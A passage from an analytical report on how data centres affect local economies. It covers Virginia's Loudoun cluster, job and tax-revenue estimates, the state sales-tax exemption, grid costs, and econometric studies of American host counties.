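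The federal government had already drawn computing companies to the area. An earlier JLARC review traces the cluster to government laboratories and data-processing contractors that came in the 1940s and 1950s. In the late 1990s America Online (AOL), then the main way for Americans to get online, moved its headquarters to Loudoun. In 1998 Equinix, which rents space to networks and other companies, built its first large data centre nearby in Ashburn (Mullin 2023, *Virginia's Data Centers and Economic Development*). MAE-East later moved into an Equinix building. Each new network gave others a reason to come, because they could exchange traffic with it over a short cable.

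Loudoun County also actively sought this growth. Buddy Rizer, who joined its development office in 2007, went to Seattle to court Microsoft and Amazon. "It was not an accident," he said in the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative*. The county also reserved land for the industry near existing fibre and power lines.

Virginia's first sales-tax exemption for data centres came in 2008, but the state wrote it for one project and it applied in very few places. A general exemption followed in 2010, after Apple and Google had chosen North Carolina. By then Loudoun had its fibre, its main exchange and its largest early companies, so the tax break cannot explain why the cluster is there.

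The tax exemption might explain some of the cluster's size. Data-centre floor space in Virginia more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, so most of it is newer than the exemption. JLARC also points out that the two main American markets without such an exemption, California and northern New Jersey, are smaller than their locations would suggest. This is only weak evidence of the exemption's effect, since land and electricity are expensive in both.

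### What the 74,000 jobs include

JLARC estimated that data centres support about 74,000 jobs in Virginia and add $9.1bn a year to the state's gross domestic product. Researchers at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center produced these figures with an input-output model called IMPLAN, using average spending in fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

| Jobs in an average year | Direct | At suppliers | From workers' spending | Total |
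|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and equipping sites | 35,110 | 9,945 | 13,992 | 59,047 |
| Operating sites | 4,373 | 6,615 | 3,830 | 14,817 |
| Both | 39,483 | 16,560 | 17,822 | 73,864 |

Building and equipping sites accounts for 80 per cent of the total. These jobs last only while companies keep building at the same rate, and JLARC says the industry would have to keep growing to maintain this level of economic impact.

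A single building also employs far more people during construction than afterwards. Operators told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on a site at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. A typical finished building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. Pay averages about $100,000 a year. The building has one worker for every 5,000 square feet, while some distribution centres have one for every 650.

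To estimate the effect of construction, the researchers scaled up operators' reported spending to cover sites that do not use the exemption. They left out land, because buying it only moves money from one owner to another. They counted all spending on buildings as local, along with a quarter of spending on equipment and software. That came to $4.2bn for buildings and $3.7bn for equipment in an average year.

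JLARC's estimate depends heavily on the assumed 25 per cent local share for equipment, though JLARC notes that Virginia has no major server manufacturer. About 7,000 of the 35,000 direct jobs involve making and installing equipment. If the true local share were 10 per cent, the estimate would fall by about 4,200 direct jobs, plus the jobs they support elsewhere.

When estimating the effects of operations, the researchers corrected a flaw that could affect many similar studies. The IMPLAN economic model has no separate category for data centres, so analysts use a broader one that includes software and document scanning. Companies in that category spend less than 1 per cent of their output on electricity, whereas data-centre operators say electricity makes up about 40 per cent of their running costs. Correcting for this reduced the estimated number of jobs generated by each operating job by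 about a fifth.

Like other input-output estimates, the result is a gross figure. The researchers estimated that the state could have supported about 5,000 jobs by spending the exemption money on other things, which reduces the total to about 69,000. They did not adjust for construction workers who would have found other work anyway. If half of the 28,000 employed directly would have found other building work in Virginia, the net gain would be 14,000 jobs smaller, before counting any effect on suppliers.

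The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) estimates 31,502 direct and additional jobs from operations alone in fiscal 2025, about twice JLARC's 14,817. Growth explains some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from how the two estimates treat contractors. JLARC halved the headcount that operators reported, because its model adds contractors later as supplier jobs. The department's estimate starts from the full headcount of 9,395 and adds about as many jobs per worker as JLARC's does, so it may count contractors twice.

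### Loudoun's tax revenue

Loudoun's county government has gained more clearly than the labour market. Virginia's counties tax business equipment as well as buildings, and data centres contain a lot of expensive equipment. Loudoun collected $154m in tax on computer equipment in fiscal 2018. It expects $1.3bn from data centres this year (Sowers, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, 2026), which is almost 40 per cent of the county's tax revenue (Marketplace, *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end*, 2026).

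Data centres cost Loudoun County little to serve, because they bring few families who need schools. Mullin cites an estimate that in 2020 the county received $424.7m from them and spent $32.3m on services for the industry and its employees. The estimate comes from a study for the Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group, but even if the services had cost several times as much, the county would still have received far more than it spent.

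Loudoun used the money for schools and roads, and cut its property-tax rate by about 30 per cent over a decade. The Blue Ridge Leader reports that the latest budget keeps the rate at $0.805 per $100 of value, but the average homeowner's bill will rise by about $141 because homes are worth more. The county is reducing its tax on cars to compensate, and still taxes data-centre equipment at $4.15 per $100.

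Other counties have given up much of this revenue. JLARC found that counties would collect between $0.4m and $10.8m over five years from a data centre with $150m of equipment, depending on their tax rates and how quickly they assume the equipment loses value.

Loudoun's tax revenue from servers is less secure than revenue from a tax on land. Servers lose taxable value every year, so the county's income from a site falls until the owner replaces them, usually after about five years. The Department of Taxation notes that more companies now keep equipment longer. If many of Loudoun's operators do the same, the county's revenue will fall even without any data centres closing.

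Approving more sites has kept the total rising, but suitable land is running out and residents increasingly object. One retired teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop data centres. In 2023 the county created a fund to cover unexpected falls in revenue. Its proposed budget for fiscal 2026 put $47.7m into the fund, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. That is less than 4 per cent of what data centres now pay the county in a year.

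### What the state gives up

Virginia exempts servers, cooling equipment, generators and similar purchases from sales tax. To qualify, an operator must normally invest $150m and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. The exemption cost the state about $3m in fiscal 2010. In fiscal 2025 operators reported saving $1.94bn. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) puts the figure at $1.6bn, which matches the operators' total excluding the 1 per cent local sales tax.

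JLARC found that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gives up through the exemption. The Department of Taxation reports $1.70 because it includes local taxes, and about two-thirds of the revenue in its calculation goes to local governments. The exemption therefore takes money from the budget of the whole state, while the largest gains go to the few counties with many data centres.

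Even the combined return depends on how much investment would have come anyway. The department assumes a but-for share of 90 per cent, which JLARC estimated in 2019. A study for the State of Georgia put the share there at only 30 per cent. The department's own figures show how much this matters. It expects investment from fiscal 2024 and 2025 to produce $5.3bn in state and local tax over five-year periods, at a cost of $3.2bn in lost sales tax, for a net gain of $2.1bn. Without the exemption, the investment that still came would pay both kinds of tax:

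revenue without the exemption = (1 − but-for share) × ($5.3bn + $3.2bn)

| But-for share | Revenue without the exemption | Effect of having the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | $0.9bn | $1.3bn gain |
| 75 per cent | $2.1bn | About zero |
| 30 per cent | $6.0bn | $3.9bn loss |

The exemption pays for itself only if at least three-quarters of the investment depended on it. That is possible, since neighbouring states all offer something similar, but Virginia's fibre and customers would have attracted some companies anyway.

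A dispute over the exemption nearly stopped the state from passing a budget in 2026. The Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years early. The House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to keep it, and Spanberger argued that the state had made an agreement with the companies. In June legislators kept the exemption until 2035 but added a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) reports that legislators expect the tax to raise $1.2bn over two years, well under half of what the exemption costs. Legislators also ordered a study of how to phase out or change the exemption.

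For the 100 MW site in the earlier example, the new tax would be about $7.8m a year, slightly more than the operators' wages. The state will refund anything it collects above a cap, according to the Royal Examiner's *How Virginia Became the World's Data Center Capital and How It's Going*. Once collections reach the cap, more data centres will not raise the state's revenue from this tax.

### Electricity bills and the PJM grid

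Virginia's data centres draw about 5,050 MW, roughly as much as 2 million households. Water has been less of a problem, and JLARC found that most sites use no more of it than a large office building does.

In 2024 JLARC concluded that data centres were paying the full cost of serving them. It still expected other customers to pay more, because utilities would have to build power plants and lines for the new demand. It estimated that by 2040 a typical household supplied by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month in today's money.

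Part of the increase came much sooner, through the capacity market. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. Utilities pay for this commitment on top of the electricity itself. PJM bases the amount of capacity it buys on its forecast of peak demand, plus a reserve. Plants in the same area generally receive the same price, so when forecasts rise faster than supply, customers pay more for the old plants as well as the new ones.

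The main price in PJM's capacity auction rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. The total cost rose from $2.2bn to $14.7bn. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auction without data centres and attributed $9.3bn of the cost, or 63 per cent, to them. Across that auction and the next two, it attributed about $23bn of the $47bn total to data centres.

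These figures cover data centres throughout the PJM region, including some that were forecast but not built. Retirements of old plants and stricter rules on how much capacity each plant can offer also raised the price. The monitor's estimate is compatible with JLARC's finding that data centres paid their full share. Even when a utility divides its costs fairly, households will pay more if data centres have raised the price for everyone.

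In November 2025 Virginia's regulator created a separate class of electricity rates for very large users, according to George Mason University (2026). The new class can change how a utility divides its costs among customers, but it does not lower the price that PJM's auctions set.

### Skills and local firms

When a data centre project ends in Northern Virginia, construction workers have usually been able to move to another one nearby instead of leaving the state. A local electrical workers' union told JLARC that its apprenticeship programme had grown from 300 to 500 apprentices per training course in several years, mainly because of data centres. A fully trained electrician earns about $56 an hour, or $116,000 a year before overtime, and doesn't need a degree.

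This is better evidence of lasting skills than a count of construction jobs, but it does not show how many apprentices finished or where they worked afterwards. Enrolment figures for the data-centre operations courses at Northern Virginia Community College would have the same weakness.

Finished sites also need regular work from outside firms. A data centre has hundreds of electrical and mechanical parts that wear out, and owners often change the cooling and wiring when they install new servers. With hundreds of buildings close together, a contractor can specialise in this work without depending on one owner.

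Some manufacturers have set up in Virginia to be near their data-centre customers. Airedale by Modine, whose parent company is based in Wisconsin, built a factory in Rockbridge County, in the Shenandoah Valley, to make chillers for data centres. Its manager told Mullin that clients valued having it close by. JLARC found that other suppliers of electrical equipment, cooling systems and fibre had also moved to Virginia or expanded there because of the data-centre market.

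The cluster has produced at least one company that builds data centres in other countries. DuPont Fabros, a developer based in Washington, built many of its data centres in Ashburn before Digital Realty, a larger American company, bought it in 2017. By then one of its founders, Hossein Fateh, had started another developer, CloudHQ, which has a campus in Ashburn and projects in Europe and Latin America. Experience gained in Loudoun thus helped to create a second company that works abroad, much as ITRI's former staff helped to create companies in Taiwan. But the four companies that dominate the industry, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, all have their headquarters on the West Coast.

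It is also hard to separate the skills that data centres brought to the region from those it already had. AOL employed about 5,300 people in Ashburn at its peak in 2004, according to Ashburn Magazine's *The Legacy of AOL*. That is nearly as many as worked in operating all of Virginia's data centres in 2021. Government contractors employed many more technical workers. Data centres added to an already skilled workforce, so a place that starts without these employers would probably gain less.

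### Boydton, a remote site

Boydton, a town of a few hundred people near the North Carolina border, has had a Microsoft data centre since 2010. Microsoft chose surrounding Mecklenburg County mainly because officials had a suitable site ready, according to JLARC. The company has announced expansions nearly every year since, and the county has used the tax revenue to build schools.

Employment has grown less. In 2021 Southern Virginia, the region around Boydton, had about 330 data-centre operating jobs, against 4,920 in Northern Virginia, according to NVTC's *2022 Virginia Data Center Report* (2022). Southern Virginia received about 10 per cent of the state's data-centre investment between 2009 and 2018, but had only 6 per cent of the jobs.

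Pay is lower outside the main cluster too. JLARC's model implies about $104,000 a year for each direct operating job in Northern Virginia and $65,000 in the rest of the state, which includes Boydton and the larger Richmond market. Lower living costs explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that operators outside Northern Virginia face less competition for technicians.

Microsoft has expanded repeatedly in Boydton, giving builders more than one chance to work there, which is unusual for a remote site. Few poorer parts of Virginia have been able to follow its example. In 2020 the state lowered the requirements for its tax exemption in distressed areas to 10 jobs and $75m of investment, but very few data centres have qualified under the new terms. Many of these areas lack the large, flat sites near high-voltage lines that data centres need.

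## What studies of American counties found

Boydton has a large Microsoft campus but relatively few data-centre jobs. One town may not be typical, so economists have compared hundreds of American counties with and without data centres. Their estimates range from no lasting gain to thousands of extra jobs in a typical host county.

### Why simple comparisons overstate the gains

Operators first look for places with strong power lines, fibre, suitable land and often water, and compare taxes and other costs only among those places. Such places tend to be large and already growing quickly. An economist who compares them with all other counties will credit the data centre with growth that would have happened without it, an error called selection bias.

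Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, found that employment in counties that later hosted data centres was growing faster than elsewhere well before the centres arrived. Private employment in these counties grew by 13.6 per cent between 2003 and 2007, against 7.8 per cent in other counties. If that gap persisted, employment in the host counties would grow by almost 6 percentage points more than elsewhere every four years, even without a data centre.

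Bahar and Wright found that data centres appeared to raise private employment by 15 per cent in a standard comparison with county and year effects. These effects account for fixed differences between counties and for changes common to all counties in a given year, but not for differences in how fast counties were growing. Methods that accounted for earlier growth reduced the estimate to between 4 and 5 per cent, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect was selection bias, because data centres tended to go to counties that were already growing faster.

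The right comparison also depends on the type of site. *The Contours of the Cloud*, a study from MIT's Center for Real Estate, found that colocation companies favour places that are well connected and close to cities, while the location of hyperscale sites is harder to predict. A county that is a fair comparison for a rented colocation building in a city may therefore be a poor one for a hyperscale cloud campus on farmland.

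### Building a comparison for each county

In a May 2026 draft, Bahar and Wright used about 770 data-centre openings. Their main source of locations had no opening dates, so they looked up when volunteers first drew each building on OpenStreetMap, a free online map. They studied 93 counties whose first large data centre (over 100,000 square feet) opened between 2008 and 2024. They left out Northern Virginia and other established hubs.

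For each host county they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of counties that never had a large data centre. A computer might find that 40 per cent of county A, 35 per cent of county B and 25 per cent of county C together followed the host's employment closely in the years before the opening. If the host then pulls ahead of this mixture, the gap is the estimated effect:

effect = log of jobs in the host − weighted average of the log of jobs in the comparison counties

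Six years after the first opening, the draft's estimates were as follows.

| Outcome | Estimated change | At the median host county |
|---|---|---|
| All private employment | 4.2 per cent | About 4,400 jobs |
| Construction employment | 10.9 per cent | About 700 jobs |
| Information employment | 22.4 per cent | About 500 jobs |
| Average weekly pay | 2.8 per cent | |
| House prices | 2.0 per cent, not statistically significant | |

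The information sector includes telecommunications, publishing, film and broadcasting as well as data processing. Construction jobs did not disappear after the first large data centre opened, probably because about half of the counties later got more. The estimates therefore describe what happens after a county gets its first large data centre, and often include the effects of later ones.

Bahar and Wright tested whether host counties had taken jobs from their neighbours. They found that employment in counties next to hyperscale hosts rose slightly at first, then returned to where it would have been otherwise. Across whole commuting zones, the areas within which most people both live and work, the gain in employment was 1.7 per cent.

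But 4,400 jobs is a high figure, though not an impossible one, for a few buildings with small staffs. The median host county had two large sites. At 200 staff each, the top of the draft's range for hyperscale sites, they would employ 400 people. Adding the 700 extra construction jobs gives 1,100, and the other 3,300 would have to come from suppliers, workers' spending and other businesses that the sites attracted. That is three further jobs for each direct one, compared with the benchmark of about 2.5 that the draft cites for high-tech industries.

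Bahar and Wright also ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation for 300 counties that never had a data centre as if one had opened there. In about 63 per cent of these counties, employment differed from its synthetic control, in either direction, by at least as much as the hosts' average gain. The test is harsh because one county's employment varies much more than an average over 90 counties. Still, if a single county's employment grew by an extra 4 per cent after a data centre opened, that growth alone would not show whether the data centre was the reason.

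### Completed and cancelled projects

Bahar and Wright have since revised their comparison and results. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarises the revised study, which covers about 1,500 sites. The study compares areas where companies built data centres with areas selected for 52 projects that companies announced but later cancelled. Developers had chosen both groups of areas, so both should have had suitable power, land and fibre.

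Over the first decade, employment in data processing rose by 56 per cent and employment in telecommunications by 43 per cent. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent. The employment estimates amount to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county.

The earlier estimate of 4,400 jobs and the new one of 150 are not directly comparable. The earlier figure covered every private job in the county, including jobs in shops and on building sites, while the new one appears to cover only the industries most closely tied to data centres. These industries are small, so large percentage rises add few jobs. If a county has 180 data-processing workers, a rise of 56 per cent adds about 100. The draft's estimate of 500 extra information jobs is a closer match for the new figure, and on that comparison the estimate fell by more than half.

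The brief gives no new estimate for total employment. Its editor's note says the new results revise the earlier ones on employment, wages and house prices, so the 4,400 figure is no longer current.

Using cancelled projects as the comparison also has a weakness, because companies do not cancel at random. The comparison would overstate the effect of data centres if companies gave up where the grid was full or the economy was weakening, and understate it if well-off residents blocked projects in places that were growing anyway. With only 52 cancellations, a few unusual places could also change the result. Even so, places that a developer chose and then abandoned are probably a better comparison than places that no developer considered.

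### Cloud campuses, rented buildings and tax breaks

In the May draft, information employment rose by 43 per cent in counties with only hyperscale sites and did not rise in counties with only colocation sites. Part of this difference comes from county size. Before any large data centre opened, the median hyperscale county had about 36,000 private jobs, while the median colocation county had 366,000.

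The 43 per cent gain amounted to about 290 jobs. In a typical colocation county, that many jobs would have raised information employment by only about 2 per cent, which would be hard to detect. Bahar and Wright therefore paired counties of similar size, and still found a difference of 36 percentage points. There were only 22 pairs, and the counties in some pairs may still have differed a good deal.

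The revision reports a smaller difference between hyperscale and colocation sites. Data-processing employment grew around both, but telecommunications employment grew only around hyperscale sites. Brookings explains that a cloud campus needs high-capacity fibre and centres to manage its network, while a colocation company's tenants may have no local staff.

The draft also suggests that one site is not enough to raise information employment. Total employment rose by 4 to 5 per cent however many sites a county had, but information employment rose clearly only in counties with four or more. This fits the earlier point that technicians and contractors need other employers and customers nearby.

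State tax incentives equalled about 2 per cent of construction investment in the median hyperscale county and 62 per cent in the median colocation county. Bahar and Wright conclude that power and fibre mostly determine where hyperscale sites go, and that subsidies may matter more for colocation. If so, tax breaks have the most influence over colocation sites, which do the least for local employment.

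Both percentages are rough. The draft divides each state's annual subsidy among the host counties in its sample, although much of Virginia's goes to hubs that the sample excludes. Many states do not publish what their subsidies cost. Even a small subsidy might decide between two similar sites, and Bahar and Wright say that they cannot estimate the share of data centres that would not have been built there without one.

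### Texas counties

Texas publishes a list of the data centres that receive its tax incentives, which gives researchers unusually good records. Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026), in a study also called *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, used data on the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024. They found that construction employment grew faster for a short time, but they found no lasting gain in information or in professional and technical services. Neither large nor small data centres attracted a cluster of technology employers.

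Their main method was difference-in-differences. Suppose that employment in an industry rises from 1,000 to 1,150 in a county that gets a data centre, and from 1,000 to 1,100 in counties that do not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

(1,150 − 1,000) − (1,100 − 1,000) = 50 jobs

The calculation is reliable only if both groups would have grown equally without the data centre. Economists can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups grew equally beforehand. Michael Hicks included such checks in his preliminary results for Texas. In construction as a whole and in computer systems design, counties that later hosted data centres were already growing at a different rate from the others, so Hicks gave the estimates for those sectors no weight in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*.

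One branch of construction, non-residential building, did pass the check. It is the branch most likely to build a data centre, and each opening added about 195 jobs there. Hicks also estimated 153 extra data-processing jobs per opening, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

That number is near the middle of the range of 100 to 200 jobs in Bahar and Wright's revision, so the two studies may disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. An increase of 150 jobs is 0.15 per cent of employment in a county with 100,000 jobs, and ordinary fluctuations can easily hide it. Finding no significant effect therefore does not prove that a data centre created no jobs, but it is evidence against claims that a data centre transforms a local economy.

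Hicks also warns that official statistics can overstate job creation. Since 2010, American employment in data processing has grown by 256,000, while employment at wired telecommunications companies has fallen by 294,000. Some of the same people may be doing similar work under a new industry code, in which case a county can gain data-processing jobs on paper without gaining any in total. This relabelling could also affect the revision's 56 per cent figure, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because telecommunications employment rose around the revision's hyperscale sites too.

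Hicks and colleagues think that data centres fail to attract technology companies because AI training can run far from its users. Most of the Texan sites in their data opened before the current boom in AI training, so this explanation needs separate evidence. Hicks and colleagues also cite a projection that Texas's incentives will cost $9bn by 2030, and call the incentives an inefficient way to create local jobs.

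### Metropolitan and rural counties

A data centre might have little effect in most places but a larger effect where local firms can supply it. In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026), Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech compared counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. They found that employment was on average 0.9 per cent higher over the first three years and about 3.5 per cent higher in the longer term. Wages eventually rose by 5 per cent and the number of business establishments by 4.7 per cent.

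Metropolitan counties received nearly all of these gains. Their employment rose by about 4.1 per cent and their wages by 5.5 per cent. The effects on jobs and wages in less populous counties were negligible, although rural unemployment fell slightly. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* explains that cities already have the contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers that a data centre needs. Rural sites often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in specialist services from outside the county.

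Bahar and Wright found the opposite pattern in their draft, with a gain of 5.6 per cent in "rural" counties and 3.3 per cent in "urban" ones. But they counted any host with below-median employment as "rural". The median host had roughly 100,000 private jobs, so many of these were probably small cities. Yue and Zeng's split is more useful for a town like Boydton.

The metropolitan estimate may still contain some selection bias. Data-centre companies are likely to prefer the cities with the best prospects, and choosing comparison counties that look similar does not remove unmeasured advantages. This bias is less of a concern for the rural result. If operators choose the most promising rural counties and those counties still gain almost nothing, the true effect is unlikely to be large.

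### Using fibre routes to predict where data centres go

Another way to reduce selection bias is to find something that attracts data centres but does not otherwise affect the local economy. Economists call it an instrument. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used a type called a shift-share instrument, which multiplies two things:

predicted growth = a county's historical suitability × growth of the industry outside America

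The "share" measures how suitable a county was for data centres long ago. The "shift" is the growth of data centres abroad, which no single American county can have caused. If data centres expand worldwide, counties that were suitable long ago should receive more of them for reasons unrelated to their recent economic prospects.

The first version of the study combined two such predictions. One was a county's closeness to a long-distance fibre node multiplied by the growth of data-centre revenue in China. The other was the county's share of America's urban college population in 1980 multiplied by growth in the rest of the world. Alvarez and colleagues then measured changes in about 3,100 counties between 1995 and four later dates, the last being 2020.

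Research on American counties found that when a county's cumulative data-centre revenue became about 2.7 times as large, total employment rose by 3.9 per cent and data-processing employment by 29 per cent by 2020. Construction employment rose much more in the periods ending in 2005 and 2010 than in later periods.

The 1980 college population is a doubtful instrument, because educated cities have grown faster for many reasons besides data centres. Alvarez and colleagues also estimated an employment gain of about 17.5 per cent when they considered only whether a county had ever had a data centre. This adds to the doubt, because it is larger than the 15 per cent Bahar and Wright found before they accounted for selection bias.

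The estimates also weakened when Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state. The gains in data processing, establishments and house prices remained, but the effects on total employment, construction and electricity prices were no longer statistically significant. Differences between states may have produced those effects.

The revised version has a more convincing instrument. It combines the growth of large-scale facilities outside America with two features of each county: whether the terrain made long-distance routes cheap to build, and whether there are access points where a data centre can join the fibre network. Fibre companies often followed railways because someone had already assembled the land. The economists found no systematic relationship between the instrument and how counties were doing before the modern expansion began.

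With this instrument, Alvarez and colleagues again found lasting gains in employment and the number of establishments, and a shorter-lived boost to construction. But good transport routes attract warehouses and factories as well as fibre, and warehouses grew rapidly in the same years as cloud computing. The check on earlier growth can't rule out that warehouses and factories caused the gains.

### Jobs per megawatt

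Simon Buechler and Lyndsey Rolheiser related jobs to the size of the site. Their study for the MIT Center for Real Estate covered 1,584 data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023. According to Corbett (2026), in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*, employment rose slightly in the first two years and more after three to five years, when it reached about 2.74 jobs per MW. For a 100 MW site:

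100 MW × 2.74 jobs per MW = 274 jobs

If the site employs 100 operators, as in the earlier example, 174 of these jobs are elsewhere in the local economy. Virginia's input-output estimate for operating jobs works out to a similar rate of about 3 per MW, although its employment and power figures come from slightly different years.

According to Costa (2026), in *Estudo observa pouco impacto dos data centers no mercado de trabalho americano*, most of the new jobs were in transport and warehousing, security, technical services and property. Restaurants and shops, where induced jobs would normally appear, showed little sign of growth. The warehouse jobs are harder to explain, since a finished data centre receives few goods. Developers of warehouses and data centres may want the same flat land near main roads, in which case some of the 2.74 jobs would have come without the data centres.

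The same rate gives 2,740 jobs for a 1 GW campus, but this is not a sound forecast. Few of the sites that opened before 2024 were close to 1 GW. Staffing does not grow in proportion to power, because a site with ten times the capacity does not need ten times as many guards or control rooms. Newer chips also use more power per rack, which adds megawatts without adding many racks to maintain.

Skinner reports that large hyperscale sites often employ a few dozen to a few hundred people. A 1 GW campus with 300 staff would need about eight other local jobs for every job on site to reach a total of 2,740.

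Scaling by floor space can produce even larger errors. Revelio Labs' *Not all data centers are created equal* found that colocation companies employ far more people per square foot than hyperscale operators. It then applied rates per square foot to more than 700 data centres under construction and suggested that they might eventually have between 700,000 and 2.5 million on-site jobs. Even the lower figure averages about 1,000 jobs per site, whereas Bahar and Wright put a typical hyperscale campus at 50 to 200.

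### Why the estimates differ

The studies use different comparisons, but they also measure the effects of different things.

| Study | Event or change studied | Jobs counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, May draft | First large site and any that followed | All private jobs in the county | 4 to 5 per cent more |
| Brookings, on the revision | First large site | Apparently data processing and telecommunications | About 100 to 200 more |
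| Hicks and colleagues | Data-centre expansion in Texas | Construction, information and professional services | No lasting gain |
| Yue and Zeng | First data centre | All jobs in the county | 3.5 per cent more on average |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Revenue growing to 2.7 times its earlier level | All jobs in the county | 3.9 per cent more |
| Corbett, on the MIT study | Each megawatt of capacity | Jobs in the surrounding area | 2.74 more |

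A county that gets one data centre may get four more, and an estimate that follows the county for a decade will include the effects of all five. An estimate for each additional opening will be smaller. The length of time studied also matters. In most of the studies that found gains, the gains built up over several years, but Hicks, in preliminary work, looked closely at only the two years on either side of an opening.

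The studies that found total employment rising by 3 per cent or more also share a weakness, because they all used either comparison counties that developers may not have considered or an instrumental variable that may also predict other kinds of growth. The estimates based on cancelled projects and on Texas's records are smaller. A typical data centre probably adds a few hundred lasting local jobs at most, though larger gains are possible in cities and in places that attract several sites.

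Even this conclusion applies mainly to an older kind of data centre. Most of the sites in these studies served websites, company software and cloud storage. A study whose data end in 2024 can estimate effects six years after opening only for sites that opened by 2018. The data in the first version of Alvarez and colleagues' study end in 2020, and the MIT data end in 2023.

Today's training campuses are also much larger. According to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), the whole country added between 1.1 GW and 6.2 GW of data-centre capacity a year from 2015 to 2024, excluding cryptocurrency sites. A single 1 GW campus has almost as much capacity as the country added in the slowest of those years. Building one could employ several thousand people for years, a bigger shock than most counties in the data experienced. Such a campus is likely to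 employ fewer permanent staff per megawatt and to place much greater demands on the grid. Older data can't show the net effect of these differences.

### Wages, house prices and water

Evidence that data centres raise pay has weakened as methods have improved. In a draft, Bahar and Wright found that average pay rose by about 3 per cent, with similar gains for new hires and for people who stayed in their jobs, but in their revision they found no change. Yue and Zeng, however, find a rise of 5 per cent in the longer term, nearly all of it in metropolitan counties.

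Alvarez and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that "wages", meaning total wages on a county's tax returns, rose by 5.9 per cent by 2020. The number of returns also rose by 5.9 per cent, so wages per return did not change. Data centres may have brought more taxpayers to a county without raising the average taxpayer's pay.

The findings on house prices are more consistent. The revision puts the increase at 2 to 5 per cent, or $6,000 to $15,000 on a $300,000 home. Alvarez and colleagues first estimated a larger increase. They found that where a county's data-centre revenue had grown to 2.7 times its earlier level, house prices had risen by an extra 18 per cent of their 1995 value by 2020. Prices had roughly doubled in the average county, so this made homes about 8 per cent more expensive than they would otherwise have been.

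Higher prices benefit homeowners, provided they can pay any increase in property tax. A renter whose pay has not changed is likely to be worse off. A town where most people rent could therefore lose from a project that raises its total income.

The only estimate for water comes from Alvarez and colleagues' revised version, which found a sustained increase in withdrawals by public water suppliers. This measure includes water for new residents and businesses as well as for cooling, but excludes private wells and the water that power stations use to generate the site's electricity.

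### Electricity prices

Economists disagree about whether data centres have raised or lowered retail electricity prices. Yue and Zeng found that prices rose by about 5 per cent after a data centre started operating. They could study only counties where a utility served a small enough area to isolate the effect, and they are less certain of this estimate than of their others.

Alvarez and colleagues also found an increase in electricity prices, which in their revised version appeared later than the effects on jobs. Its size is unclear. The estimate in the first version is 0.009, which would mean less than 1 per cent if interpreted like most of the study's estimates. But the same table gives the average change in electricity prices over 25 years as 0.038, and American prices rose by far more than 3.8 per cent in that time. These figures look more like dollars per kilowatt-hour, in which case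 the increase would be about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a noticeable amount.

Watten and colleagues found the reverse. They estimated that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 3.5 per cent between 2015 and 2024, and by about half as much in the period from 2019. The explanation lies in how utilities recover their costs:

average price = (fixed costs + running costs) ÷ kilowatt-hours sold

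A hypothetical utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, has $100m of fixed costs and spends another 5 cents on each kilowatt-hour, so its average price is 15 cents. A data centre then buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $10m a year to fixed costs, the average price falls to 14.2 cents, because the data centre shares the cost of the existing grid. If serving it adds $20m, the price stays the same, and if it adds $30m, the price rises to 15.8 cents. The same data centre could therefore lower bills on a grid with spare capacity and raise them on one that is full.

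To deal with selection bias, Watten and colleagues used the length of highway planned for each state in a 1947 national plan. Fibre often runs along highways, so the plan helps to predict where data centres went, and its planners weren't considering today's electricity prices. Watten and colleagues also adjusted for each state's population and economic output.

This instrument has problems too. Highway length partly reflects a state's land area, which affects the cost of power lines. The plan never changes, so the economists could not use it while also adjusting for all permanent differences between states. Estimates without the instrument were close to zero. The lead author works at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, which gain from selling more power.

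The results may conflict partly because they describe different places. A small utility may have to pay for a new substation, which raises local prices, while across the state the extra sales help pay for the rest of the grid. Watten and colleagues' data also stop in 2024, before the sharp rise in PJM's capacity prices took effect in June 2025.

Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result, as could data centres using less power than utilities expected, because other customers would then have to pay for the unused equipment. The average effect across states up to 2024 was probably small in either direction, but that is little reassurance for a region whose grid is already short of capacity.

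### What the data can show about skills

None of these studies measures what workers learned. Their closest evidence is which industries grew, what those industries paid and how many workplaces opened.

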